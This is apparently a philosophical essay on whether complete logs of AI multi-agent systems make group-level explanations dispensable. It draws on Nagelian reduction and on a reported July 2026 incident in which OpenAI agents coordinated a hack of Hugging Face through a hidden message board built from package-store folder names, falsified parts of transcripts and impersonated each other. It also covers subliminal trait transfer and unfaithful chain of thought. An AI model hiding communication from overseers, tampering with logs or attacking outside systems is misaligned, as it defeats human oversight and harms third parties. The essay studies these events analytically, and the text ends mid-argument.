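# Do Complete Logs of AI Agents Make Collective-Level Explanation Dispensable?

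## What the logs hold and what "dispensable" can mean

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that act in a shared environment and can affect one another, usually by sending messages. For example, five such agents might maintain a software project. A planner divides up the work, a coder writes the changes, a tester runs them, a reviewer comments on them, and a release agent publishes finished versions. On Wednesday, the project's supervisor reviews the week's messages and says that the team wants to ship on Friday. This explains, among other things, why the coder put off a large rewrite and why the tester ran only the short tests. A collective-level explanation like this one is about the group and its beliefs, aims, norms or organisation.

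The supervisor also has a log, the stored record of what the agents received, wrote, reasoned and did. Every line concerns something that one agent or one tool did, and none concerns the team. So the remark about the team may add something to the log or only abbreviate it. Anyone who has to write up the conduct of many agents faces the question of which it does. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face. Investigators faced the same question afterward.

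### What each layer of a log records

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The program combines instructions, recent messages and stored notes into a text and sends it to the model, which returns more text. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as one for editing a file or messaging another agent, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so earlier information is available to it only if the program includes it again. All the information available to an agent in a given call is therefore either in the text sent to the model or in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

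The log is a record of a group only because it includes messages. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a log as communication-level only if it includes messages between agents, handoffs of tasks or exchanges under a protocol. Records of each agent's own model calls and tool calls do not qualify. In the example, a log without messages would show all five workers hurrying but nothing connecting them.

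Memory consists of the notes that outlast a single call. TRACE, the auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), logs when the program selects a memory, how it inserts the memory into the model's input, and how the memory changes afterwards. It also stores every tool call, every change to workspace files, and the complete input before every model call. If the tester wrote "Friday release, skip the long tests" on Monday, the note might have had no effect until Wednesday, when the program put it back into the input. With the inputs on file, an investigator can read what the tester received instead of guessing from its behaviour.

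Tool calls are the agents' actions on the world outside the conversation, and a log usually records the tool's name, its inputs and outputs, and whether the call worked. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a benchmark for finding the agent and the step behind a failure, stores a run as an ordered sequence of steps. Each step is a single action by one identified agent, together with the full input that agent received, so no step can be attributed to a group. The team is therefore absent from the log partly because of the format, and its absence should not be treated as a finding.

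The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The survey's category covers only reasoning that the agent explicitly exposes as it runs, so it excludes the computation inside the model.

That leaves the weights and the random seeds. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program then draws one at random. The seed fixes the sequence of draws. People who rent a model from a provider often have access to neither the weights nor the seeds. TRACE handles part of this by storing both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, since a name may not refer to one stable model. SymTrace, the debugging tool in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), records the result of each model call and tool call in order, so that an investigator can replay the run without the seeds. To find out what the tester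 would have done had the planner written "Monday", the investigator has to run the model again, because the recorded results cover only what did happen.

A complete log, in the idealised sense, contains all of these layers in full. We assume such a log in order to grant those who think group talk is dispensable all the data they could ask for. We can then ask whether they are right.

### The shorthand reading

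The dispute itself is much older than AI. Émile Durkheim was defending explanation by social facts in the 1890s, and his usual opponent in the textbooks is Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* calls it the dispensability debate. Methodological individualists hold that social science should explain only by way of individuals, their beliefs and their actions. Holists hold that it also needs explanations such as "the government called the election in May because it believed this would help it win". (A few once held that it needs only those. That view has few if any defenders left, so both sides now accept individual-level explanation and argue about whether the other kind can go.)

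A group attitude is a belief, aim or intention that someone ascribes to a group, as in the election example. On the shorthand reading, such an ascription only abbreviates statements about individuals, which can replace it without loss. For example, saying that Microsoft intends to increase profits would be a shorter way of saying that its managers, board members or shareholders intend this. List gives this example in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* before arguing against the shorthand reading.

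*Methodological Individualism* (Ylikoski 2017) quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who allows social scientists to speak of firms and nations for two reasons. Such terms may be "harmless shorthand", or they may be a second best that people use because they lack data or fine-grained theories. These cases are hard to tell apart in human groups, because data are always lacking. Nobody can read a record of a committee member's memory, or hold the same meeting again with one remark changed. An investigator who has the five agents and a complete log of them can do both. If group terms still help explain what the agents do, missing data cannot be the reason.

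Elster's other gap, the lack of fine-grained theories, is harder to close. The weights are only data, and someone who has all of them still has no theory of why the tester skipped the long tests.

Philosophers also disagree about a prior question, which is what the shorthand stands for. Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* surveys the candidates. Seumas Miller holds that a joint action needs no group intention, only individuals who each have the same end and correctly believe that they will realise it together. Michael Bratman requires the members' intentions to mesh, though they need not match. For example, the coder plans to finish on Thursday, and the tester keeps Friday morning free. Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment that binds the members into one subject. David Velleman thinks that an intention need not be a mental state and can be a commitment in speech or writing,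 which the members share once it is public.

These proposals can give different verdicts on the same log. Suppose the reviewer favours Monday in its private notes but commits to Friday in the shared channel. "The team wants to ship on Friday" is then false if it means that all five agents have that goal, but true if it means that the team has publicly committed itself. The log contains both facts, and more logging would not settle which meaning the supervisor had in mind. Shussett traces the philosophical disagreement to two widely accepted claims that are in tension. The first is that a truly collective intention cannot be a mere sum of individual ones, and the second is that it must belong to the individuals who take part. The shorthand reading keeps the second claim and gives up the first.

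### Four claims under one word

Calling the team's wish dispensable may mean that the project contains nothing beyond the agents and their messages, files and tools. Philosophers usually express this as supervenience, which means that group-level facts cannot differ unless some agent-level fact differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club while its members' beliefs and relations stay the same. Likewise, an exact copy of the software project, including every message, memory and weight, could not have a team that wants Monday if the original team does not. Hardly anyone on either side denies this.

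A second possible meaning is that every group-level truth follows from agent-level truths. This can be false even if supervenience holds, because supervenience guarantees only that group-level truths depend on agent-level truths, not how. A team can want a date because its agents voted for it, because they defer to the planner, because the release agent's calendar settles the matter, or through some arrangement nobody has thought of yet. In each case the agents fix what the team wants, but it does not follow that anybody can list, in terms of agents alone, all the conditions under which a team wants something. A derivation needs a premise linking the two levels, as in what philosophers of science call Nagelian reduction, and the log does not contain one.

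In the third sense, group terms are dispensable if dropping them makes prediction and intervention no worse. This can fail even when the derivation succeeds. Suppose the project's rules supply the missing premise by stating that the team wants a date if at least three of the five agents have it in their plan files. The planner, the coder and the tester have Friday, so it follows that the team wants Friday. Now the supervisor wants a delay and deletes the date from the tester's file. Judging by the facts used in the derivation, the release should slip, because only two agents still have the date. But an hour later the tester's file has Friday again, because each agent also has an instruction to fill an empty date with the one most common in the channel. A supervisor who thought of the team as wanting Friday would have been less surprised, because when people ascribe an aim, part of what they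 mean is that it tends to survive a small obstacle.

The individualist can reply that the complete log includes the weights and the instructions, so someone could have rerun the five agents with the tester's file altered and seen the date come back, without referring to a team. This is correct for a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, but an investigator with a deadline may be unable to do the reruns. The third claim therefore needs to specify whose predictions it is about.

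Fourth, "dispensable" can mean that an investigator can understand the events without group terms. Suppose that reruns take little compute after all, and that a program returns the right forecast for any change the supervisor enters. It forecasts that the date will still be Friday if the planner's note is deleted or the coder is replaced. After a thousand correct forecasts, the supervisor can predict and steer the project as well as anyone could, but may still not know why the date doesn't move. A group-level explanation would give them the reason, which is that the team has settled on Friday and whoever joins picks up that date.

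Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, because the last does not imply the others. In a quiet week with forty messages, for example, a person could read everything in an hour and understand the Friday release well without thinking about teams or deriving anything.

| What "dispensable" claims | In the example | The check that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing exists beyond the agents | No sixth party in the project wants Friday | Ask whether two projects could match in every agent-level fact and still differ as teams; only a complete enough record would reveal the agent-level difference |
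| Every group-level truth follows from agent-level truths | The files and messages of the five entail that the team wants Friday | State the linking premise, derive the statement from the log, and try cases where the group's conclusion differs from its members' |
| Prediction and intervention lose nothing | Five names serve as well as "the team" for forecasting or delaying the release | Compare both descriptions on length and on forecasts for unseen parts of the log; then change an agent and see which description gave the right result |
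| An investigator can understand the events | The supervisor can follow the week agent by agent | Give someone the agent-level account alone and ask about new cases; find out whether any summary they used already had a group in it |

The comparison of length comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a description shorter than a list of the data.

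### The log as the whole explanation

Individualists are reasonably suspicious of explanations that appeal to collectives. According to Ylikoski's history, writers such as J. W. N. Watkins and Elster wanted to rid social science of laws of history that override individual action, and of loose talk about what a class or a nation wants. The same worry applies to AI agents. "The team wanted to ship on Friday" does not identify the agent that proposed the date, the message that spread it, or the permission that let an undertested version out. A supervisor can revoke a permission but has no comparable way to change what a team wants. On this view, the log, read in order, is what Watkins called a rock-bottom explanation, and the sentence about the team is a half-way one.

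Individualists disagree about the status of half-way explanations, and Ylikoski separates three versions of their view. In the strongest, non-individual properties explain nothing. In the middle version, which seems to be Elster's, they can stand in for a proper individual-level explanation until one is available. In the weakest, they are legitimate explanations as long as they have a satisfactory basis in individuals. Ylikoski prefers the weakest, which he notes many anti-individualists could also accept. The choice has practical consequences for someone with a log. Under the weakest version, the writer of an incident report may give "the team wanted to ship on Friday" as the explanation without going into more detail, provided that the log entries that support it are on file.

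The weak point in the individualist's position is the line between individual and social facts. Geoffrey Hodgson, whom Ylikoski discusses, asks whether explanation may draw on individuals alone or also on the relations between them. The first option is hard to carry out, and the second lets structures and institutions back in. A log individualist plainly needs the second, since messages are relations. The release agent's right to publish is easy to classify as a fact about that agent, because it is a line in a configuration file. The instruction to copy the date most common in the channel is harder. Each agent has its own copy of the instruction, but "most common in the channel" is a statistic over everybody's messages, and the Stanford Encyclopedia includes the statistical properties of groups in its list of what holists commonly count as social phenomena. If such a statistic counts as an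 agent-level fact, the individualist can explain why the date came back. Otherwise, the explanation relies on an unacknowledged group-level fact. Ylikoski fairly complains that nobody has drawn this line in an agreed way, and an investigator would do well to draw it before reading the log, before any conclusion depends on it.

The same question applies to a single agent, which consists of parts such as a model, a prompt and a memory file. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that if minds are also made of smaller agents, agency doesn't belong to any one level more than to the others.

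### The case for keeping the group

Defenders of higher-level explanation mostly accept supervenience and defend their view on other grounds. List argues that ascribing agency to certain organised groups is indispensable for explaining what they do, and that if a property is indispensable for explaining a thing's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe the thing has it. Economics and international relations therefore give us provisional reason to believe that firms and states are agents. List does not count every group as an agent. Pedestrians on a street fail the test, and so do workers on strike, because they act together but only the individual workers are agents. A group of five software agents could pass or fail.

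But the argument does little to settle the question here, because its first premise is the point in dispute. Even if its second step succeeded in showing that the team is real, that would leave open whether anyone needs to mention the team in an explanation. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) criticizes List and Philip Pettit's case for group agents whose attitudes nobody can readily reduce to, or predict from, facts about the members. As its title suggests, one can believe in group agents and still think them redundant in explanation.

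A better argument is based on what would have happened otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Frank Jackson and Pettit compare two explanations of a rise in crime. One is that unemployment rose, and the other is that particular individuals lost their jobs, grew frustrated and turned to crime. Both are true, but the first adds the information that others would have turned to crime if those individuals had not. List and Spiekermann (2013) build a criterion on this idea in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, taking a cause to be whatever systematically makes a difference to the effect. On their criterion, if the effect would have followed from the group-level property however the individuals had realised it, then that property made the difference, rather than the particular arrangement of individuals.

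This also answers the individualist who proposed to rerun the agents. The reruns would forecast the Friday release correctly every time. But they would also show that the release did not depend on which three agents had the date in their files, so an explanation that cites those three picks out the wrong cause. An individualist can respond that this robustness is a fact about the five agents, each of which is disposed to copy the prevailing date. That response is strong, but it raises again the question of whether a prevailing date is a fact about agents.

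The criterion is useful to someone with a log because it can support either kind of explanation. List and Spiekermann require a group-level explanation only where the regularity is robust to changes in its individual-level realisation, and they leave other cases to the individualist. If the release had slipped as soon as the supervisor cleared the tester's file, the individualist's account would have been the right one for that week. Political scientists have to argue such cases from history because they can't swap the members and observe the result, but the supervisor can do this with five agents whose weights are on file.

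## Checking how complete the record is

The supervisor can rerun the week with a different tester only if the record is good enough to start from. No real log is complete in the idealised sense, so an investigator must find out what is missing before concluding anything about group terms. Some gaps are practical, and better logging would have closed them. Only the gaps that would remain in a perfect archive bear on whether a complete log would make collective-level explanation dispensable.

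The investigators of the July 2026 incident published a long account of what their records lacked. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another.

### Which channels the log covers

METR worked with a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and with about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covers one agent's run and includes its raw chain of thought. The two collections overlap because a message posted to the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that posted it. An investigator can therefore use one collection to find gaps in the other.

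To check how complete the record was, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI systems search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found it for 93 messages. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a section. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the share that can be traced to a specific action is wide, from about 86% to 97%.

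In early August the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then found that it could trace only 25% of around 300 messages about the attack to a writer in that set. Someone reading those transcripts would have found plenty of relevant material and had little reason to suspect that most of the activity was missing. METR writes that it was still very unsure at this stage how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. OpenAI produced the final set with a simpler search that covered nearly every agent that had used the board.

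Tracing a sample drawn from the board misses messages that went elsewhere. The agents also left messages in other parts of the same software system. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through that system. METR finds this consistent with its own understanding but did not check it carefully. Agents also shared some files through outside services. METR's only evidence on the amount comes from scanning transcripts, which suggested a small minority. The 95% is a share of communication through one system and the 90% is a share of activity on one board, so multiplying them would not give an overall figure for completeness.

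Recorders on every connection and shared disk would have closed these gaps. But the incident also shows a difficulty that more recording would not remove. The agents built their board inside a store of software packages by creating folders and using the folder names as messages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving notes for one another in the store since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see its significance, because they did not think of a package store as a place where agents talk.

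The part of the store that METR studied held about 20 million files and folders, of which roughly 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent. A reader with a perfect archive of all 20 million would still have to decide which were messages. A folder name is a message only if one agent wrote it for others to read, and the name alone does not show whether that is so. METR relied on the letters "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages so that they would come first when sorted in reverse alphabetical order. An OpenAI researcher helped to examine the remaining entries, which did not look like intentional communication. The investigators therefore used a habit that the agents shared to select the record they would explain. An individualist can reply that this habit consists of what each agent did, and may be right. Either way, someone has to interpret the agents'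 behaviour before there is a log of messages to analyse.

### Influence through training

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages if a developer trains one on material that another wrote. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the July activity was being trained while agents were using the earlier board. METR also reports one researcher's remark that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigation did not cover that question. A log that starts on 7 July can show that an agent was ready to cooperate but not how it became so.

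*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of this influence that a reader of the training data would miss. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a general tendency toward harmful answers.

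Teacher and student had to start from the same underlying model or very closely matched ones, and the effect mostly disappeared between different models. The student also had to be trained on the numbers; the preference did not carry over when the researchers only put the numbers in the student's prompt. So five agents with fixed weights cannot pass traits to one another this way during a week's work, however many messages they exchange. Traits could pass this way if the developer later trained the next version of the tester on this week's output.

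A developer could close the practical part of this gap by archiving the training data with a note of which model wrote each item. The rest would remain, because a person could read every number in the archive and never learn about the owls. Learning about them would require working out how training on the numbers changes a particular set of weights.

### Whether the entries can be trusted

Agents can also alter records. METR reports that investigators found agents had deliberately falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small tests and easy to spot. More skilful falsification would be harder to notice, so the figure could be too low. METR thinks large-scale tampering would have left some cases of intermediate severity, and it found none. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no large-scale tampering occurred, and METR doesn't claim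 that it does.

Other entries disappeared by accident. Occasionally an agent's working environment reverted to an earlier state, which also deleted the most recent part of its transcript. METR estimates that 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board was lost this way. The agent's memory also reverted, but its messages stayed on the board, and one agent reasoned about seeing messages that it had written but did not remember sending. Suppose this happened to the tester in the software project. At noon it posts "long tests are off", then it loses the last hour, and at one o'clock it reads its own note without remembering it. The remaining log is enough to explain what the tester did after one o'clock, because the tester had no more information than the investigator has, but not why it wrote the note.

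Authorship was uncertain too. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by mistake. METR was at first unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and became more confident once it could use the larger set of transcripts to trace nearly every message to its writer. This is a basic check to make before describing the agents in group terms, since one agent posting under five names is not a team.

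The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run. METR estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running a clock command. It then tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose time it knew. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test over-represented stretches where known times are close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

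Errors of this size can reverse an explanation. The date "Friday" may have spread from the coder to the tester or the other way, depending on which of them wrote it first. METR ran into this problem with a technique that one agent announced to the board and many others copied. At least three agents seem to have found it earlier without anyone adopting their versions. One possible reason METR gives is that its timestamps are wrong.

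A developer can keep the log where agents cannot reach it, timestamp each action, and require signatures on messages. Even with these measures, investigators cannot confirm from the log alone that it is complete, so they will always want a second record that the agents could not have altered.

### Whether the run can be repeated

Playing back stored results, as SymTrace does, shows the same events every time, so it can't test whether the agents would do the same thing again. That requires rerunning them, and the second run can differ from the first even with the same instructions.

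Sampling is the best-known cause of differences between runs, and saving the seed deals with it. Greedy decoding avoids sampling by always taking the most probable piece of text. Its output can still differ between setups, although people often assume it is repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors, and how many requests they handled together. The models' accuracy varied between setups.

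The variation comes from rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that mathematically identical computations can give different results when the order of operations differs. That order can depend on who else is using the server. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that software may split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes.

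Most such differences are too small to matter. But if "Friday" and "Monday" are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. The chosen word then becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and in a multi-agent system the planner's word also becomes input for the coder and the tester.

This gap is a practical one, since engineers can remove much of the variation. In the 2025 tests, it almost vanished when the models computed with 32-bit numbers, but was large with one of the two common 16-bit formats. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specially written processor routines that make outputs bit-for-bit identical, whatever the batch. Remedies that slow the computation less are also less effective. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents one that makes outputs at different precisions agree more often, but does not guarantee that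 they are the same. It reduced speed by under 4% on the processor tested. An investigator who hopes to rerun agents should therefore record the hardware, number format and software versions along with the seeds.

Outside websites are a harder case. For playback, the log only has to store what each site returned. But suppose the investigator reruns the week with the planner writing "Monday", and the coder uses the extra time to look up a manual that it never opened in the original run. The log doesn't contain that page, and the live version may have changed. Even a log that is complete in our sense contains only what the environment did in the original run, so it may lack responses that a rerun needs. The investigator can build a stand-in for the outside world, but then the result also depends on how good the stand-in is.

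Some questions don't need an exact replay. For finding out whether the team would usually have shipped on Friday with a different tester, a hundred reruns with different seeds are more useful than one perfect replay. Exact replay matters more for questions about single events, such as whether one message caused one reply.

Neither kind of rerun was possible for the July incident. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The weights presumably still exist, so the obstacle is a practical one. For now, any claim about what one agent or the whole board would have done in other circumstances rests on a single observed run.

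### When a provider withholds weights or reasoning

Someone who rents a model can rerun an agent only while the provider offers that model. The provider may also change the model without changing its name. *Beyond Reproducibility* mentions a partial remedy for such changes, comparing outputs over time under settings that should be deterministic. A difference in the outputs can show that the provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version.

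Providers also often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. This can bias an investigator's conclusions about group terms. In the earlier example, a reviewer favours Monday in private but commits to Friday in the shared channel. If the log omits the private reasoning, the investigator sees five agents committed to Friday and no sign of disagreement. Velleman's account, on which an intention can be a public commitment, will then seem to fit the team perfectly, because the log contains only public commitments.

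OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning and attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts. Readers of the published report see less. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Nobody outside METR and OpenAI can check those paraphrases. This gap is also a practical one, since a different agreement would have closed it.

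### Whether anyone can read what was captured

Most of the July transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so METR had to hand much of the reading to AI systems, which made errors. More time and readers would have helped with the length, but the messages were also hard to understand. METR quotes one message and says it does not know what two of the phrases mean.

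The agents seemed to understand the messages better. The first message on the board asked for ideas because a bug had "no consumer", and gave almost no background. METR says that agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, even when the messages appeared to contain too little context. It suggests that the agents may already have shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

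If METR is right, a complete log would still contain everything that made the messages intelligible, since it would include the task descriptions and the weights. The remark is therefore not evidence that anything existed beyond the agents, but it does show that reading all the messages may not be enough to follow the conversation. The agents may also have understood the messages for less interesting reasons, such as having read neighbouring messages or guessed. One could test METR's suggestion by showing the same message to the same model with an unrelated task and to a different model with the same task, then comparing the replies. This test would also require access to the model.

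Having the weights on file does not help a reader much. A large model has many billions of them, no single weight stores the preference for Friday, and the same weights help produce text on unrelated subjects. Interpretability researchers try to find larger units inside the model that a person can understand. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of a small language model with components that are easier to interpret. The substitute predicted the same next piece of text as the original about half the time. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same group used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

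One figure measures how well a substitute imitates the original and the other is the researchers' own judgement, so neither is the share of a model's computation that anyone understands. Both date from early 2025 and come from short prompts, whereas an agent that works for days reads millions of tokens. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) has a more modest aim, which may suit an investigator better. It compares a model's internal states with its visible reasoning to detect when the two diverge. The signs of divergence lie in how content moves from layer to layer, and no single layer reveals them. A detector like this could warn the supervisor not to rely on the tester's stated reasons, but it would not provide the real ones.

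### What the chain of thought is worth as evidence

The chain of thought is the part of the log that most resembles a list of reasons, so its faithfulness matters a great deal. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. The usual test is to intervene and observe the effect. If researchers alter the written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the reasoning is weak evidence about how the model reached that answer.

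Results on current models are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and models used it without mentioning it. In one of them, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine openly available models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, and most often the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. These models were of modest size, and the method is better at detecting when an answer forms than at detecting what the model believes.

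*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites METR's investigation as an example of researchers interpreting a group of agents through their reasoning. Ordinary reasoning is hard to check by machine, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can verify every step. They trained small models only on correct reasoning. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. But on the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Over half of these invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

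They also trained models on damaged reasoning. A model trained on text with a tenth of the words in each solution's sentences shuffled answered about as well as one trained on clean text, although none of its reasoning passed the check. Models trained on reasoning taken from other problems still got 82% of the familiar problems right, but short problems raised that figure considerably. On the longest familiar problems, these models scored about 20%, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on clean text, so the content of the reasoning clearly mattered when problems were long enough.

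It is uncertain how far this result applies to the July agents. The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and did only arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they measured whether the reasoning was valid, and that an invalid trace might still faithfully record a faulty computation. But the result does give a reason for caution about unfamiliar situations, such as an agent discovering a secret message board.

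However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This should apply to much of what an agent writes during a long job, because the model retains nothing between calls. If the tester writes "skip the long tests" and a later call acts on that line, the line is one of the causes of the tests being skipped. A remark that the tester is skipping them "for the team" may have had no effect. Investigators can therefore rely more on an agent's plans than on its stated motives, and should be most careful with motives that mention the group.

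This gap may narrow in future logs, because *Measuring AI Reasoning* reports that training can make models depend more on the reasoning they write. But the gap would remain even in a perfect archive of existing agents, because we would have their weights but still lack a theory of them.

### Two separate conclusions about group terms

An incomplete log weakens the case for dropping group terms today. Suppose an investigator writes that the agents on the board believed a scorer would read their transcripts. To replace this sentence without loss, the investigator would have to say what each of roughly 1,200 agents believed. But they have most of the transcripts and not all of the activity, they cannot rerun the agents, and their evidence of what any one agent was thinking is only partly reliable. A general statement about the agents is the best they can do.

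We may not need such sentences if the log is complete. A group term that stands in for missing data is an example of Elster's second best, and it is no longer needed for that purpose once the data arrive. METR saw this on a small scale. During its first visits, it took "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a phase in one of the agents' large collective projects. The fuller set of transcripts showed that the word was part of an agent's name. The incomplete record had made the agents look more organised than that word justified, and more data favoured the individual-level reading.

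Better logging would not make an agent's weights easier to read, but this difficulty does not favour the holist either. If nobody can read an agent's reasons from its weights, and its chain of thought is only partly reliable, then neither "the tester believes the long tests can wait" nor "the team wants to ship on Friday" is an entry in the log. An investigator has to infer both from what the agents wrote and did. An individualist who replaces the team's aim with the aims of five agents therefore has to defend five interpretations, but may still be right to prefer them.

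## Deriving a group-level statement from the record

Suppose an investigator has worked out, with confidence, what each agent believed. A statement about the group may or may not follow from these results. If it does, anyone who accepts the agent-level statements is already committed to the group-level one, and this is the case in which the shorthand reading is most plausible.

### Nagel's two conditions

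The standard account of such derivations comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, to reduce one science to another is to explain its laws by a theory that usually belongs to a different subject. His main example is the reduction of thermodynamics, the science of heat, to mechanics. Thermodynamics includes this law for gases:

pV = nkT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the number of molecules, k a constant and T the temperature. Mechanics has no term for temperature. But if we assume that a gas consists of many tiny elastic particles moving equally in all directions, mechanics gives

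pV = (2/3)nE

where E is the average kinetic energy of a particle. The two right-hand sides match if T equals 2E/3k. Once a physicist adds that equation as a premise, the gas law follows by substitution.

Nagel draws two conditions from the example. Connectability requires assumptions that link any term missing from the reducing theory, such as "temperature", to terms that the theory has. Derivability requires the laws to follow logically from the reducing theory and these assumptions together. Philosophers call the linking assumptions bridge principles. For AI agents, the schema is:

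agent-level theory + bridge principles ⟹ group-level law

The bridge is necessary because, with a few irrelevant exceptions, a valid argument cannot have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises. Nagel therefore thinks Laplace was wrong to claim that an intelligence could predict the future in every detail from the positions and momenta of all particles and the forces on them. Such a being could not deduce that a room will be warm without a premise about warmth. Likewise, someone who has only a complete log cannot deduce a statement about a "team" without a premise about teams.

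A log on its own entails nothing about "the team", but this gives holists little support, because the same point applies in every science. In Nagel's example, mechanics can predict how a clock's hands will move but not how its temperature will vary, because mechanics has no term for temperature. Few people would conclude from this that a clock is more than its parts. The important question is whether anyone can supply a good bridge between the terms in the log and statements about the team.

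Later philosophers relaxed the demand that the original law follow exactly. Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that one often derives a corrected version of it. The gas law above is accurate only for gases far from the point where they turn liquid. If physicists assume instead that molecules take up space and attract one another, they can derive van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. *Nagel on reduction* notes that Nagel recognised the importance of approximation in 1970 but not in 1961.

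Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend the account in this looser form. They argue that its alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that do not refute it. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, sets out their version in three steps. The first adds assumptions about the particular case to the reducing theory and derives a special version of it. The second uses bridge principles to replace the terms of that special version with those of the reduced theory. The third shows that the result is strongly analogous to the original law, meaning that it shares the essential terms and fits the evidence at least as well. The added assumptions must not entail the law by themselves or bring in concepts foreign to the reducing theory.

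### An agent-level theory and a group-level law

Suppose the software project has grown to ten agents that share a message board. The supervisor has noticed that when the group believes something, agents who join later act on it. To derive this, the investigator first needs an agent-level theory, which can consist of two rules:

output of agent i at step t = f(weights of i, context of i at t, seed of i at t)

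context of i at step t+1 = g(context of i at t, messages and tool results that reach i)

The context is the text the program sends to the model. The second rule specifies which messages the program puts into each agent's next context. Given the starting contexts and the outside world's responses, the two rules determine everything the ten agents write.

These rules are general, since they also apply to contexts that never occurred. Most of the log instead records particular events, such as "agent 7 read the board at 14:10." *Unity of Science and Reduction* distinguishes describing events from knowing the laws that explain them, and these entries are only descriptions. The weights are an exception. They are stored as numbers, but together with the software that runs them, they imply a probability for every possible output in every possible context. An investigator with both therefore has an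 agent-level theory of the kind Nagel's model needs, even though nobody can read it.

Deriving a single event from this theory is straightforward in principle. To show why agent 7 posted a particular message, the investigator applies the first rule to the agent's weights, context and seed, and obtains the message. This derivation needs no bridge principle because its conclusion contains no group term.

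The supervisor's generalisation is harder, because it also covers newcomers who never joined and claims that nobody posted. If six agents joined during the week and all six acted on what the group believed, that is evidence for the generalisation but does not entail it. To derive it, the investigator needs something like the following:

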